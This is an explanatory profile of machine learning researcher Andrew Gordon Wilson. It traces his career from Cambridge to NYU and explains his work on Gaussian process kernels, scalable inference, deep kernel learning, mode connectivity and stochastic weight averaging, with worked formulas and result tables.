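# Andrew Gordon Wilson: career and research from Gaussian processes at Cambridge to deep learning at NYU

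## Who is Andrew Gordon Wilson, and how did he get from Cambridge to NYU?

Andrew Gordon Wilson is a machine learning researcher and a professor at New York University (NYU), in the Courant Institute and the Center for Data Science. He studied mathematics and physics and wrote a PhD at Cambridge on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It can be used to fit a curve to data and estimate the uncertainty of the fit at every point. Wilson now works mainly on the theory and empirical science of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

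Many people first encounter Wilson's work through software. GPyTorch, a library for Gaussian processes, came out of a collaboration during his years at Cornell. He and his colleagues also developed stochastic weight averaging, a training procedure built into PyTorch, a widely used deep learning framework. Others know his papers on why neural networks predict well even though many of them have enough adjustable parameters to memorise their training data. NYU's biography describes his aim as "a prescriptive foundation for building intelligent systems". On his homepage, Wilson explains that he wants an understanding that people can use to select for the properties they want in a system.

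Much of this research concerns generalization, or how well a trained model predicts on data it did not see in training. A model that generalizes poorly is like a pupil who memorises the answers to last year's exam without learning the method, and so scores perfectly on that exam but may fail this year's.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Someone who sees buses leave a stop at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20 expects the next one at 9:30, but the same observations also fit a timetable that switches to half-hourly service after 9:20. The preference for regularity comes from the observer. Without some such preference, a learner has no grounds for any prediction about 9:30, so the practical question is which preferences a model has and whether they suit the problem.

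Bayesian inference is a procedure for revising beliefs by the rules of probability. The learner gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *p(h)*, works out how probable the observed data *D* would be if *h* were true, and multiplies the two:

*p(h | D) ∝ p(D | h) × p(h)*

Rescaling the result so that the probabilities sum to one gives the posterior. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that their lost keys are in a coat and a 30% chance that they are in the kitchen. They search the coat quickly, in a way that would miss the keys half the time, and find nothing. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of finding nothing gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for the coat and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for the kitchen, which rescale to posterior probabilities of about 54% and 46%. The coat is still slightly more likely, but a Bayesian would consider both places when deciding what to do next. In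 machine learning, the hypotheses are usually settings of a model's parameters, or whole functions, and there can be infinitely many of them.

### Vancouver and Cambridge

Wilson came to machine learning from physics. He received an honours BSc in mathematics and physics from the University of British Columbia in May 2008. While he was a student there, in the summer of 2006, he worked under the physicist Matthew Choptuik on a programming language for partial differential equations, according to his CV. The language was meant to help physicists model problems in general relativity. Users supplied the equations and boundary conditions, and the software solved them numerically and generated solution templates in C and Fortran. Choptuik later co-authored a 2023 paper with Wilson on solving partial differential equations with neural networks.

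From September 2007 Wilson spent a year at TRIUMF, the cyclotron laboratory in Vancouver, devising image reconstruction algorithms for a new positron emission tomography (PET) device. PET detects gamma rays to show activity in the body rather than anatomy. His undergraduate thesis was on a liquid xenon detector for PET, particularly how to work out the position and energy of a gamma ray from the flash of light it produces. It ranked highest among the honours physics theses.

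Wilson started his PhD in 2009 at Trinity College, Cambridge, in the Department of Engineering. He returned to physical measurement during an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge from July to September 2012, working on nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, which identifies chemicals from the magnetic behaviour of their atomic nuclei. In 2014, he and six co-authors followed this with a paper on a method that treats the NMR signal as a weighted sum of decaying waves and infers the parts of that sum by Bayesian methods. According to the abstract in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications*, the method could estimate chemical concentrations from noisy signals with about 1% error, compared with about 5% for conventional spectroscopy.

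Records differ on who supervised Wilson's doctorate. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, includes him in the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Former Students and Postdocs* and marks several others, but not Wilson, as co-advised. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Andrew Gordon Wilson* lists Carl Edward Rasmussen, of the same department, as the only adviser. Ghahramani seems more likely, because his list is a university page and he co-wrote five of Wilson's conference papers between 2010 and 2014, while Rasmussen co-wrote only one paper with Wilson, for a workshop.

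Wilson dates his thesis January 2014 on his homepage and October 2014 in his CV, while the Cambridge group's list has only the year. Months can pass between the submission of a thesis and its final version, which may explain the difference. The thesis is titled *Covariance Kernels for Fast Automatic Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation with Gaussian Processes*. A kernel is the function that determines how strongly a Gaussian process correlates its values at two inputs. The new kernels in the thesis let a Gaussian process find a pattern in data and continue it beyond the range of the data.

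### Carnegie Mellon, Cornell and New York

Wilson was next a research fellow in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, from 2014 to 2016. He worked in the department's SAILING group, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Andrew Gordon Wilson wins £10,000 prize for his PhD dissertation*. His host there was most likely Eric Xing, who co-wrote six of his papers published between 2015 and 2017, including "Deep Kernel Learning", which combines neural networks with Gaussian processes.

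The subject of his invited talks then shifted from Gaussian processes to deep learning. Between January and March 2016 he gave a talk called "Scalable Gaussian Processes for Scientific Discovery" at eleven universities, including Cornell, which hired him that year as an assistant professor in Operations Research and Information Engineering. By the winter of 2018 to 2019 he was speaking at MIT, Maryland and NYU on "Uncertainty, Loss Valleys, and Generalization in Deep Learning". He also kept working on Gaussian processes. GPyTorch, a software library for them, came out in 2018, the same year as his first papers on the geometry of neural network training. At Cornell he also designed a PhD course in Bayesian machine learning, which he has continued to teach at NYU.

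NYU appointed him assistant professor in 2019, gave him tenure as an associate professor in 2022 and made him a full professor in 2024. Since November 2020 he has also been an Amazon Scholar, working one day a week according to his CV. His early projects there included A/B testing and reinforcement learning. He now works for Amazon's supply chain group on foundation models for time series forecasting, which are large models trained on a broad collection of data and then used for many separate forecasting tasks.

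His two academic homes at NYU have since become part of one school, the Courant Institute School of Mathematics, Computing, and Data Science, which the university announced on 13 November 2025. NYU Courant's *NYU Announces Courant Institute School of Mathematics, Computing, and Data Science* (2025) described a plan for the school to include the Department of Mathematics, an enlarged Department of Computer Science, and the Center for Data Science, which would gain the power to grant tenure. As of December 2026, NYU Courant lists mathematics, computer science and data science as its three departments. Computer science now spans Courant and the Tandon School of Engineering, and NYU said that its faculty would hold joint appointments in both. That appears to include Wilson, whom the NYU Center for Data Science's *Andrew Gordon Wilson* lists as Professor of Computer Science and Data Science. He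 is also affiliated with mathematics.

### Honours and service

A paper he wrote with Ghahramani during his PhD, on matrices that vary with time or other inputs, won Best Student Paper at the 2011 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In 2014 G-Research, a quantitative finance firm, gave his dissertation its £10,000 prize.

In 2022, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Wilson a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty. That year, "Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization", which he wrote with Sanae Lotfi, Pavel Izmailov, Gregory Benton and Micah Goldblum, won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper criticises a standard Bayesian way of choosing between models. The Center for Data Science calls the award a "Best Paper Award" on his profile, but Wilson calls it an Outstanding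 Paper Award.

In 2025 Wilson was a Heilbronn Distinguished Visiting Fellow at the Isaac Newton Institute, the mathematics research centre in Cambridge. He was one of five fellows that year, along with the geometer Mikhail Gromov. The scheme, described in the Heilbronn Institute's *Heilbronn Distinguished Visiting Fellows*, pays part of the cost of a visit to one of the Newton Institute's programmes. Wilson's programme, on prediction uncertainty in statistics and machine learning, ran from 6 May to 29 August and drew more than 100 researchers, as the organisers report in the Isaac Newton Institute's *Representing, calibrating & leveraging prediction uncertainty from statistics to machine learning*.

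Wilson's most recent honour is a Test of Time Honorable Mention at AISTATS 2026, the annual conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, for "Deep Kernel Learning", which was published there ten years earlier. NYU Courant's article reports the honorable mention, but its headline, *Professor Andrew Gordon Wilson Honored with AISTATS 2026 Test of Time Award*, overstates it. The mention is still decent evidence that people kept using the work.

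Wilson has also helped organise ICML and NeurIPS, two large general machine learning conferences. He chaired the industry exposition at ICML in 2019 and 2020, tutorials at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and workshops at ICML in 2024 and 2025. He has repeatedly served at both as a senior area chair, helping to oversee peer review. He also wrote the Gaussian process chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* and, with Kevin Murphy, chapters on Gaussian processes and Bayesian deep learning for Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics*, both published in 2023.

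### The group at NYU

In July 2026 the group consisted of Wilson, one postdoctoral fellow (Alan Amin) and seven PhD students: Vatsal Baherwani, Ethan Baron, Charlie Chen, Lily Li, Martin Marek, Andres Potapczynski and Shikai Qiu. The group says on its NYU page that it aims to understand "the foundations of generalization, learning, and decision making" so that it can build practical methods. It lists topics ranging from large language models and AI alignment to numerical methods and scientific discovery.

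Wilson's note to PhD applicants for 2026–2027 is much narrower. He asks for an interest in the theory and empirical science of deep learning, and says that rigorous training in mathematics or physics is usually the best fit. His example topics are generalization bounds (guarantees that, with a stated probability, error on new data stays below some number), the science of scaling, numerical methods, and epiplexity (his group's measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset).

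Wilson's funding has moved in the same direction, though several grants were for work in physics and medicine. His first large grant, shared with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, was $1.2 million from the NSF for machine learning in astrophysics (2016–2019). Later shared grants supported work on quantum matter, clinical trials and the foundations of generative models. He alone holds the CAREER grant, $485,000 for "New Frontiers in Bayesian Deep Learning", which runs to May 2027. The newest award on his CV is $1.8 million from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for work from 2025 to 2028 on guarantees about the consistency, robustness and generalization of language models. He shares it with his co-principal investigators, Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang. Amazon, Facebook, Google, Capital One and the biotechnology company BigHat Biosciences have given smaller awards and gifts.

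Five of his former doctoral students (Finzi, Izmailov, Kirichenko, Maddox and Stanton) began working with him at Cornell and finished after he moved to NYU. The table takes posts from the group's page, which is more recent than the CV, and dates from the CV.

| Name | Time with Wilson | Post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Athiwaratkun | PhD, 2017–2019 | Scientist, Together AI |
| Greg Benton | PhD, 2019–2023 | Scientist, Celonis |
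| Marc Finzi | PhD, 2017–2023 | Scientist, OpenAI |
| Micah Goldblum | Postdoc, 2021–2024 | Assistant professor, Columbia University |
| Pavel Izmailov | PhD, 2017–2023 | Assistant professor, NYU, and scientist, Anthropic |
| Polina Kirichenko | PhD, 2018–2024 | Scientist, FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) |
| Sanae Lotfi | PhD, 2020–2025 | Scientist, FAIR |
| Wesley Maddox | PhD, 2017–2022 | Quantitative researcher, Jump Trading |
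| Geoff Pleiss | PhD, 2018–2020 | Assistant professor, University of British Columbia |
| Samuel Stanton | PhD, 2017–2022 | Founder of Coefficient Bio, which Anthropic acquired |
| Ruqi Zhang | PhD, 2017–2018 | Assistant professor, Purdue University |

Pleiss and Zhang both took their doctorates at Cornell, and Wilson was not the primary adviser of either. His CV also lists five people missing from the group's page. Jacob Gardner was a postdoc at Cornell and is now an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Sanyam Kapoor finished a PhD in 2025 and went to the chipmaker NVIDIA. Alex Wang, Ian Delbridge and Patrick Nicholson were master's students at Cornell. Some of these former members now run their own groups in the same area. Pleiss and his students won the Best Student Paper Award for a paper on Bayesian optimization at AISTATS 2026, the conference that honoured "Deep Kernel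 Learning" (UBC Statistics, *Geoff Pleiss Awarded AISTATS 2026 Best Student Paper Award*).

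## What did he contribute to Gaussian processes?

When Wilson began his PhD, Gaussian processes had two practical problems. Users had to choose a kernel themselves, often by habit, and the computation became too demanding beyond a few thousand data points. In his tutorial *Scalable Kernel Learning and Gaussian Processes* (2016), Wilson calls these "two sides of one coin" because large datasets often contain the information needed to learn a good kernel.

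### How a Gaussian process makes a prediction

A Gaussian process starts with a prior over whole functions. Two things specify it: a mean function, which users often set to zero, and the kernel, written *k(x, x′)* for the covariance between inputs *x* and *x′*. A common default is the squared-exponential kernel:

*k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)*

Under this kernel, nearby inputs have similar values, and the length scale *ℓ* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance.

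Now suppose there are *n* observations, collected in a vector *y*, each with Gaussian noise of variance *σ²*. The *n × n* matrix *K* holds the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs. The vector *k∗* holds its value between a new input *x∗* and each training input. The posterior at the new input is again Gaussian:

*mean = k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y*

*variance = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k∗*

Here *I* is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, and the inverse matrix adjusts the weights for noise and for observations that duplicate each other. With one observation of 2, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a kernel value of 0.9, the predicted mean is 0.9 × 2 / 1.1, or about 1.64, and the variance falls from 1 to about 0.26. If the kernel value were zero, the observation would not change the predicted mean or variance.

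Settings such as *ℓ* are called hyperparameters. People usually choose them by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

*−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I|*

The first term measures fit to the data, and the second penalises complexity.

Both prediction and training require solving a linear system in *K + σ²I*. The usual method is a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. The triangular factor has about *n²*/2 entries, and each takes up to *n* multiplications to compute. The total work therefore grows as *n³*, so doubling the data multiplies it by eight.

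### Learning the kernel from data

Wilson's main answer to the problem of kernel choice was the spectral mixture kernel, which he developed with Ryan Prescott Adams, then at Harvard, and which also features in his PhD thesis. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, start from stationary kernels, which depend only on the difference *τ = x − x′* between two inputs. By Bochner's theorem, every such kernel is the Fourier transform of a spectral density *S(s)*, which describes how much of the function's variation lies at each frequency *s*:

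*k(τ) = ∫ S(s) exp(2πisτ) ds*

For the squared-exponential kernel, the density is a single Gaussian centred on frequency zero, so the kernel cannot represent a cycle. Wilson and Adams put Gaussians at other frequencies too. A Gaussian with mean *μ* and variance *v* has the Fourier transform exp(2πiμτ − 2π²τ²v). A real-valued kernel needs a symmetric density, so they average this Gaussian with its mirror image at −*μ*. The imaginary parts cancel and leave exp(−2π²τ²v) cos(2πτμ). Adding several such components, each with a weight *w_q*, gives the spectral mixture kernel:

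*k(τ) = Σ w_q exp(−2π²τ²v_q) cos(2πτμ_q)*

Each component has period 1/*μ_q*, and *v_q* controls how quickly its pattern loses regularity. With enough components, the formula can approximate any stationary kernel to any precision.

One component with *w* = 1, *μ* = 1/12 and *v* = 0.00001 can model monthly data with a yearly cycle. At 6 months the cosine is −1 and the correlation is about −0.99, so a high value in July implies a low one in January. The correlation is about 0.97 at 12 months and still 0.49 after five years. A squared-exponential kernel with a 3-month length scale gives a correlation of exp(−8), or about 0.0003, at 12 months, so this July's value has almost no effect on its forecast for next July. A longer length scale would not fix this, because it would also raise the correlation at 6 months, which should be negative.

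Wilson and Adams tested the kernel on monthly carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained on 200 months and forecast the next 301, about 25 years. The kernel's mean squared error was 9.5, compared with 980 to 1,200 for four standard kernels. The true readings stayed inside the model's 95% band throughout. All five kernels had matched the training data about equally well, so the gap came from their inductive biases. On airline passenger numbers, with 96 months for training and 48 for testing, the kernel's error was 460. The best standard kernel had an error of 4,200, and the other three had errors between 37,000 and 46,000.

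These were fairly weak baselines. In their textbook, Carl Edward Rasmussen and Christopher Williams model the carbon dioxide data by combining several kernels by hand, for the trend, the seasons and the irregularities. Wilson and Adams left that combination out of their error table. Still, by optimising their kernel, they found a pattern that a person would otherwise have had to spot and encode.

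The marginal likelihood has many local peaks, especially in the frequencies, so optimising it from a poor starting point can ruin the result. In the tutorial, Wilson suggests scoring perhaps 100 random starting points and optimising from the best, or first fitting the mixture to the data's empirical spectrum, but he admits that he has not found "a magic bullet".

### Reducing the cost

Wilson's thesis also used a method that saves computation when the data lie on a grid. A 1,000 × 1,000 pixel image has a million data points, so its covariance matrix has a trillion entries. If the kernel is a product of one kernel for rows and one for columns, the computer can work with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices instead. In 2014 Wilson, Elad Gilboa, Arye Nehorai and John Cunningham extended the method to grids with gaps, such as images with missing pixels, but most datasets don't lie on a grid at all.

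Wilson and Nickisch (2015), in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)*, got around this by putting the grid in the model. Earlier approximations summarised the data through *m* "inducing points", at a cost of about *m²n* operations. That kept *m* small and blurred fine structure. KISS-GP places its inducing points on a regular grid and estimates the kernel between grid points and data points by interpolation. A data point at 3.4 lies between grid points 3 and 4, so simple linear interpolation gives, for any grid point *u*,

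*k(3.4, u) ≈ 0.6 k(3, u) + 0.4 k(4, u)*

With all the interpolation weights in a matrix *W*, and the kernel's values between grid points in *K_UU*, the full matrix becomes

*K ≈ W K_UU Wᵀ*

Almost all entries of *W* are zero. On a regular one-dimensional grid, *K_UU* repeats the same values along its diagonals, so fast Fourier transforms can multiply it by a vector in about *m* log *m* operations. KISS-GP solves the linear system by conjugate gradients, which improves a trial solution step by step and uses the matrix only to multiply vectors. The number of operations grows roughly in proportion to *n*, and *m* can be as large as *n* or larger.

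Wilson and Nickisch ran their experiments on a 2011 MacBook Pro with 4 GB of memory. In one, they drew 10,000 data points from a Gaussian process with a complicated known kernel and tried to recover the kernel. KISS-GP came close in 40 minutes with 10,000 inducing points. FITC, then the most popular inducing-point method, took 7.2 hours with only 100 inducing points and failed. In another, they used 59,306 observations to fill gaps in a sound recording, and KISS-GP had less than half FITC's error in under 1% of the time. In *Thoughts on Massively Scalable Gaussian Processes*, Wilson, Dann and Nickisch (2015) developed the method further so that the computation needed for each prediction didn't depend on *n*.

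KISS-GP scales poorly with the number of input variables. With ten grid points per variable, two variables require 100 points and ten variables require ten billion. The computation needed for interpolation also doubles with each added variable. *SKIing on Simplices* (Kapoor, Finzi and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from Wilson's group, reduced the problem by using a lattice that needs fewer points.

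*GPyTorch* (2018) also reduced the computation needed for exact inference. It replaced the Cholesky decomposition with conjugate gradients, because graphics processors (GPUs) are much better suited to multiplying matrices than to factoring them. Jacob Gardner and Geoff Pleiss were joint first authors, and David Bindel, Kilian Weinberger and Wilson were co-authors. Their algorithm solves for *y* and a handful of random vectors at once, and uses the random vectors to estimate the log determinant in the marginal likelihood and the gradients needed for training. A rough, quick factorisation beforehand, called a preconditioner, reduces the number of steps. Each step takes about *n²* operations, so the total is also of order *n²* as long as the number of steps stays far below *n*.

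On exact Gaussian processes, the method ran up to 32 times faster on a GPU than Cholesky did on a CPU, whereas moving Cholesky itself to a GPU made it only about four times faster. The method's test errors were as good or better. But these exact models had at most 3,500 training points, because larger ones filled the GPU's memory. The more lasting benefit may have been convenience, since a researcher could add a new kind of Gaussian process by writing only a routine for multiplying by its kernel matrix. The examples in the paper each took 50 lines of Python or fewer.

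*Exact Gaussian Processes on a Million Data Points* (2019) removed the memory limit. Ke Alexander Wang and Pleiss led the work, with Gardner, Stephen Tyree, Weinberger and Wilson. Their program computes a block of rows of the kernel matrix, multiplies it by the current vector and discards it before computing the next, so it never stores the whole matrix. Different GPUs can work on different blocks. Training on the largest dataset, which had 1,311,539 training points on household electricity use, took 72 minutes on eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs, plus 3.4 hours of one-off preparation for predictions. After that, a single smaller GPU made 1,000 predictions in under a second.

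The table compares exact inference with the better of two popular approximations on five of the twelve datasets. Lower is better in every column. The negative log-likelihood measures both the model's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

| Dataset | Training points | Error, exact | Error, approximate | Negative log-likelihood, exact | Negative log-likelihood, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
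| Kin40K | 25,600 | 0.099 | 0.268 | −0.258 | 0.087 |
| CTslice | 34,240 | 0.262 | 0.218 | −0.894 | −0.073 |
| 3DRoad | 278,319 | 0.101 | 0.481 | 0.909 | 0.697 |
| Song | 329,820 | 0.807 | 0.803 | 1.206 | 1.213 |
| HouseElectric | 1,311,539 | 0.055 | 0.084 | −0.152 | −1.010 |

Exact inference had the lowest error on ten of the twelve datasets, but the best likelihood on only five. Likelihood matters here because it reflects the quality of the uncertainty estimates, which are a main reason to use a Gaussian process. The poor likelihood on the electricity data is probably a side effect of Wang and colleagues keeping the noise setting at or above 0.1 to avoid numerical problems. If that number is a variance, even perfect predictions could not have had a negative log-likelihood below about −0.23.

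Noack, Risser and colleagues (2025) have since gone further in *gp2Scale*, running exact Gaussian processes on more than 10 million points. They use kernels that are exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so most entries in the covariance matrix are zero. They avoid kernel interpolation, the idea behind KISS-GP, arguing that such approximations lower accuracy and restrict the choice of kernel.

### Deep kernel learning

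A spectral mixture kernel still compares inputs by the differences between their raw values. For images this works badly, because two photographs of the same object can differ in almost every pixel. Deep kernel learning passes each input through a neural network *g* with weights *w* and applies the kernel to the outputs:

*k(x, x′) → k(g(x, w), g(x′, w))*

In *Deep Kernel Learning* (2015), Wilson, Zhiting Hu, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Eric Xing first train the network in the ordinary way. They then adjust its weights and the kernel's hyperparameters together to maximise the marginal likelihood, using KISS-GP to reduce the computation. Wilson and Hu contributed equally. Salakhutdinov and Geoffrey Hinton had already fed the outputs of a pre-trained network into a Gaussian process, and Roberto Calandra and colleagues had trained both parts together, but these earlier models could handle only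 a few thousand labelled points. Wilson's team scaled the approach to larger datasets, used a more flexible base kernel and named the method.

They tested the method on 16 regression datasets with between 2,565 and about 2 million points. With a spectral mixture base kernel, it had lower error than the same network alone on 15 datasets and tied on the other one. It also had lower error than the best of several Gaussian process kernels on 13 datasets. Many of the gains over the network were small, though on Kin40K the error fell from 0.11 to 0.03. On the largest dataset, each training step took about 40% longer than for the network alone.

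Another test was to predict the angle of a rotated face in photographs of people the model had not seen. The typical error was about 6 degrees, compared with 16 for an ordinary Gaussian process. The learned kernel gave high correlations to faces at similar angles, even when they belonged to different people. In *Stochastic Variational Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2016) extended the approach to classification and to training in small batches, which they used on a set of 6 million airline delay records.

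The 2015 paper claimed that the marginal likelihood would calibrate the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found otherwise in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. On a simple problem with 200 data points, deep kernel learning produced a jagged curve that predicted badly outside the range of the data. The same network overfitted less without the Gaussian process. One record lists Rasmussen as Wilson's doctoral adviser.

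Their explanation starts from the marginal likelihood. If the kernel has an adjustable overall scale, as nearly all do, the data-fit term equals −*n*/2 at the optimum, so the optimized marginal likelihood differs between kernels only through its complexity term. One way to improve that term is to make all the data points highly correlated, and a neural network is flexible enough to do this while still fitting the training data. In the 200-point example, the learned correlations were close to 1 everywhere.

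Training on small random batches helped, apparently because the randomness stopped the optimiser from fully exploiting this loophole. On a task of predicting age from photographs, Ober and colleagues doubled the batch size from 100 to 200. The training objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, improved from 1.03 to 1.43, but the log-likelihood on test data worsened from −4.74 to −10.43.

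Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the best overall scale depends on the data and on the rest of the kernel, so substituting it into the complexity term reintroduces a measure of fit. They add that the argument would apply equally to a plain squared-exponential kernel, where an enormous length scale could improve the complexity term but training does not select one in practice.

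The algebra is correct, but the comparison with a plain kernel is less convincing. A kernel with one length scale cannot correlate all the data points without worsening the fit, and Ober and colleagues had said that the problem arises with many hyperparameters. The reply also presents no new experiments to challenge the overfitting they observed. Researchers elsewhere have accepted the finding. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) describes how a deep kernel can overfit while appearing simple, and turns to meta-learning, which draws on many related tasks.

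The two sides are closer on remedies:

- **Freezing the network after pre-training.** Wilson and colleagues list this as an option. In the age experiment with the larger batches, it gave lower test error than continuing to train the network (0.23 against 0.34).
- **Averaging over the network's weights.** Ober and colleagues favour this fully Bayesian treatment, which cured the 200-point example. In the age task it cut the test error to 0.16, but a plain network with the same treatment did equally well on error and nearly as well on likelihood. Wilson's team agree that it could help but consider it expensive.
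- **Changing the objective.** Wilson's team recommend a conditional marginal likelihood, which scores predictions of some of the data after the model has seen the rest. They report that it helps most on small datasets.
- **Weight decay.** This penalty on large weights is another of their suggestions. Ober and colleagues had already used a small amount in their regression tests, and the models trained on full batches still overfitted.

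### Current uses

By 2025 the inventors of deep kernel learning had listed applications in biological sequence design, materials science, computational chemistry, healthcare and poverty mapping from satellite images. They compiled the list themselves, and its newest application dates from 2023, so it shows how widely the method has spread better than how much people use it now. The method is attractive in these fields because it gives an uncertainty estimate after a single pass through the network.

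That estimate is especially useful in Bayesian optimisation, where a model's predictions and uncertainty determine which expensive experiment to run next. Wilson also co-authored BoTorch (2020), a software framework for Bayesian optimisation, with Maximilian Balandat, Eytan Bakshy and others. *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial on optimisation and on measuring which inputs most affect a model's output, cites GPyTorch.

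## What did he find about neural networks and uncertainty?

Deep kernel learning still relied on a Gaussian process for its uncertainty estimates. From 2018, Wilson and his collaborators also studied uncertainty in neural networks themselves. They started with the loss surface, which is a network's training error as a function of its weights. Training starts from random weights and moves downhill on this surface, so two runs usually end in different places. Researchers tended to picture these places as separate valleys, because the error rises steeply along the straight line between them.

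### Mode connectivity

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a simple curve can go around the ridge. Timur Garipov, Pavel Izmailov and Dmitrii Podoprikhin contributed equally, and Dmitry Vetrov and Wilson were co-authors. Their method takes two trained networks, with weights *ŵ₁* and *ŵ₂*, and keeps both fixed. It then introduces a third set of weights, *θ*, which determines how the curve bends:

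*φ(t) = (1 − t)²ŵ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ŵ₂*

The curve starts at *ŵ₁* when *t* = 0 and reaches *ŵ₂* when *t* = 1. Each training step picks a random *t*, measures the loss of the network at that point on the curve, and adjusts *θ* to reduce it. Over many steps, this lowers the average loss along the curve. The method also works with two straight segments that meet at *θ*.

The table gives test errors in per cent. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and VGG and ResNet are families of image networks.

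| Network and data | The two trained networks | Worst point on straight line | Worst point on smooth curve | Worst point on two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.9–7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 5.6–5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.5–4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 29.4–29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

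The worst network on the straight line between the VGG networks does no better than guessing. The smooth curve never adds more than about two percentage points of error. The two-segment path is less reliable, and on the Wide ResNet its worst error is more than double that of the trained networks.

The networks along a curve also make different predictions. For ResNet-164, averaging the predictions of one end point and a network 40% of the way along the curve worked as well as averaging the predictions of both end points. Garipov and colleagues used this finding in fast geometric ensembling, which collects several networks near the end of a single training run and averages their predictions. It cut the CIFAR-100 error from 21.5% to 20.2% in the time it takes to train one ResNet-164.

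NYU's biography lists mode connectivity as a discovery by Wilson and his collaborators, but they share the credit with Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, who reported the same phenomenon within weeks in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018). Each group's paper describes the other's work as independent. Draxler's group, in Heidelberg, used a method from molecular physics that places a chain of points between two networks and moves the chain into low-loss regions. In their deep networks, the test error rose along the path by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on CIFAR-100.

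Draxler and colleagues suggest that such paths exist because large networks have spare capacity. Suppose two solutions differ only in that two neurons have swapped roles. A network with only those two neurons would make errors during the swap. If a third neuron can take over one role while the others change, the network can keep giving correct answers. Later theory partly supports the existence of such paths. According to *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019), Nguyen proved that, under certain assumptions, all the weights with loss below any given level form one connected region. Physicists recently reported similar paths between neural networks that represent quantum systems, in *Essentially No Energy Barrier Between Independent Fermionic Neural Quantum State Minima* (2026).

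### Stochastic weight averaging

An ensemble has to run every one of its networks to make a prediction. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, asked whether one network could do nearly as well. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), changes the last part of ordinary training:

1. Train the network as usual for about three quarters of the normal time.
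2. Continue with a fairly large step size, either constant or cycling between high and low, so that the weights keep moving instead of settling.
3. After each pass through the data, or each cycle, add the current weights to a running average: *w_SWA ← (n·w_SWA + w)/(n + 1)*, where *n* is the number of networks already in the average.
4. If the network uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, run through the data once more to recompute the scales for the averaged weights.

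Averaging weights can approximate averaging predictions when the networks are close together. Each network's weights equal the average weights, *w_SWA*, plus a deviation *Δᵢ*. To first order, its prediction differs from that of the averaged network by the gradient times *Δᵢ*. The deviations sum to zero, so these differences cancel when the predictions are averaged, and only second-order terms remain.

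Izmailov and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a broad region of good solutions, and averaging the weights gives a point closer to the middle. The difference in distance can be large when there are many dimensions. If the weights behaved like independent draws from a Gaussian with a million dimensions and unit variance, each draw would lie about 1,000 units from the centre, but the average of 25 draws would lie about 200 units away. In one experiment with a constant step size, the individual networks were about 65% accurate on CIFAR-100, and a network with their averaged weights was 81.7% accurate.

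Compared with ordinary training of the same length, SWA raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 72.6% to 73.9% for VGG-16, from 78.5% to 79.8% for ResNet-164 and from 80.8% to 81.5% for a Wide ResNet. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, it raised the accuracy of three networks by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points. The ImageNet comparison is less controlled, because the SWA networks were trained for ten more passes through the data after the original training.

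The averaged networks often had slightly higher training loss but lower test error. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the flatter region around the averaged networks, where a small shift between training and test data hurts performance less. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether flatness alone can explain generalization. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that averaging reduces noise and so may substitute for lowering the step size.

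According to NYU's biography, SWA inspired sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), model soups and model merging. SAM trains a network specifically to reach flat regions. Model soups average several networks fine-tuned separately from the same starting model, and model merging extends this to networks fine-tuned for different tasks. The shared starting model matters because an average of unrelated networks can perform badly, as the straight-line results above show.

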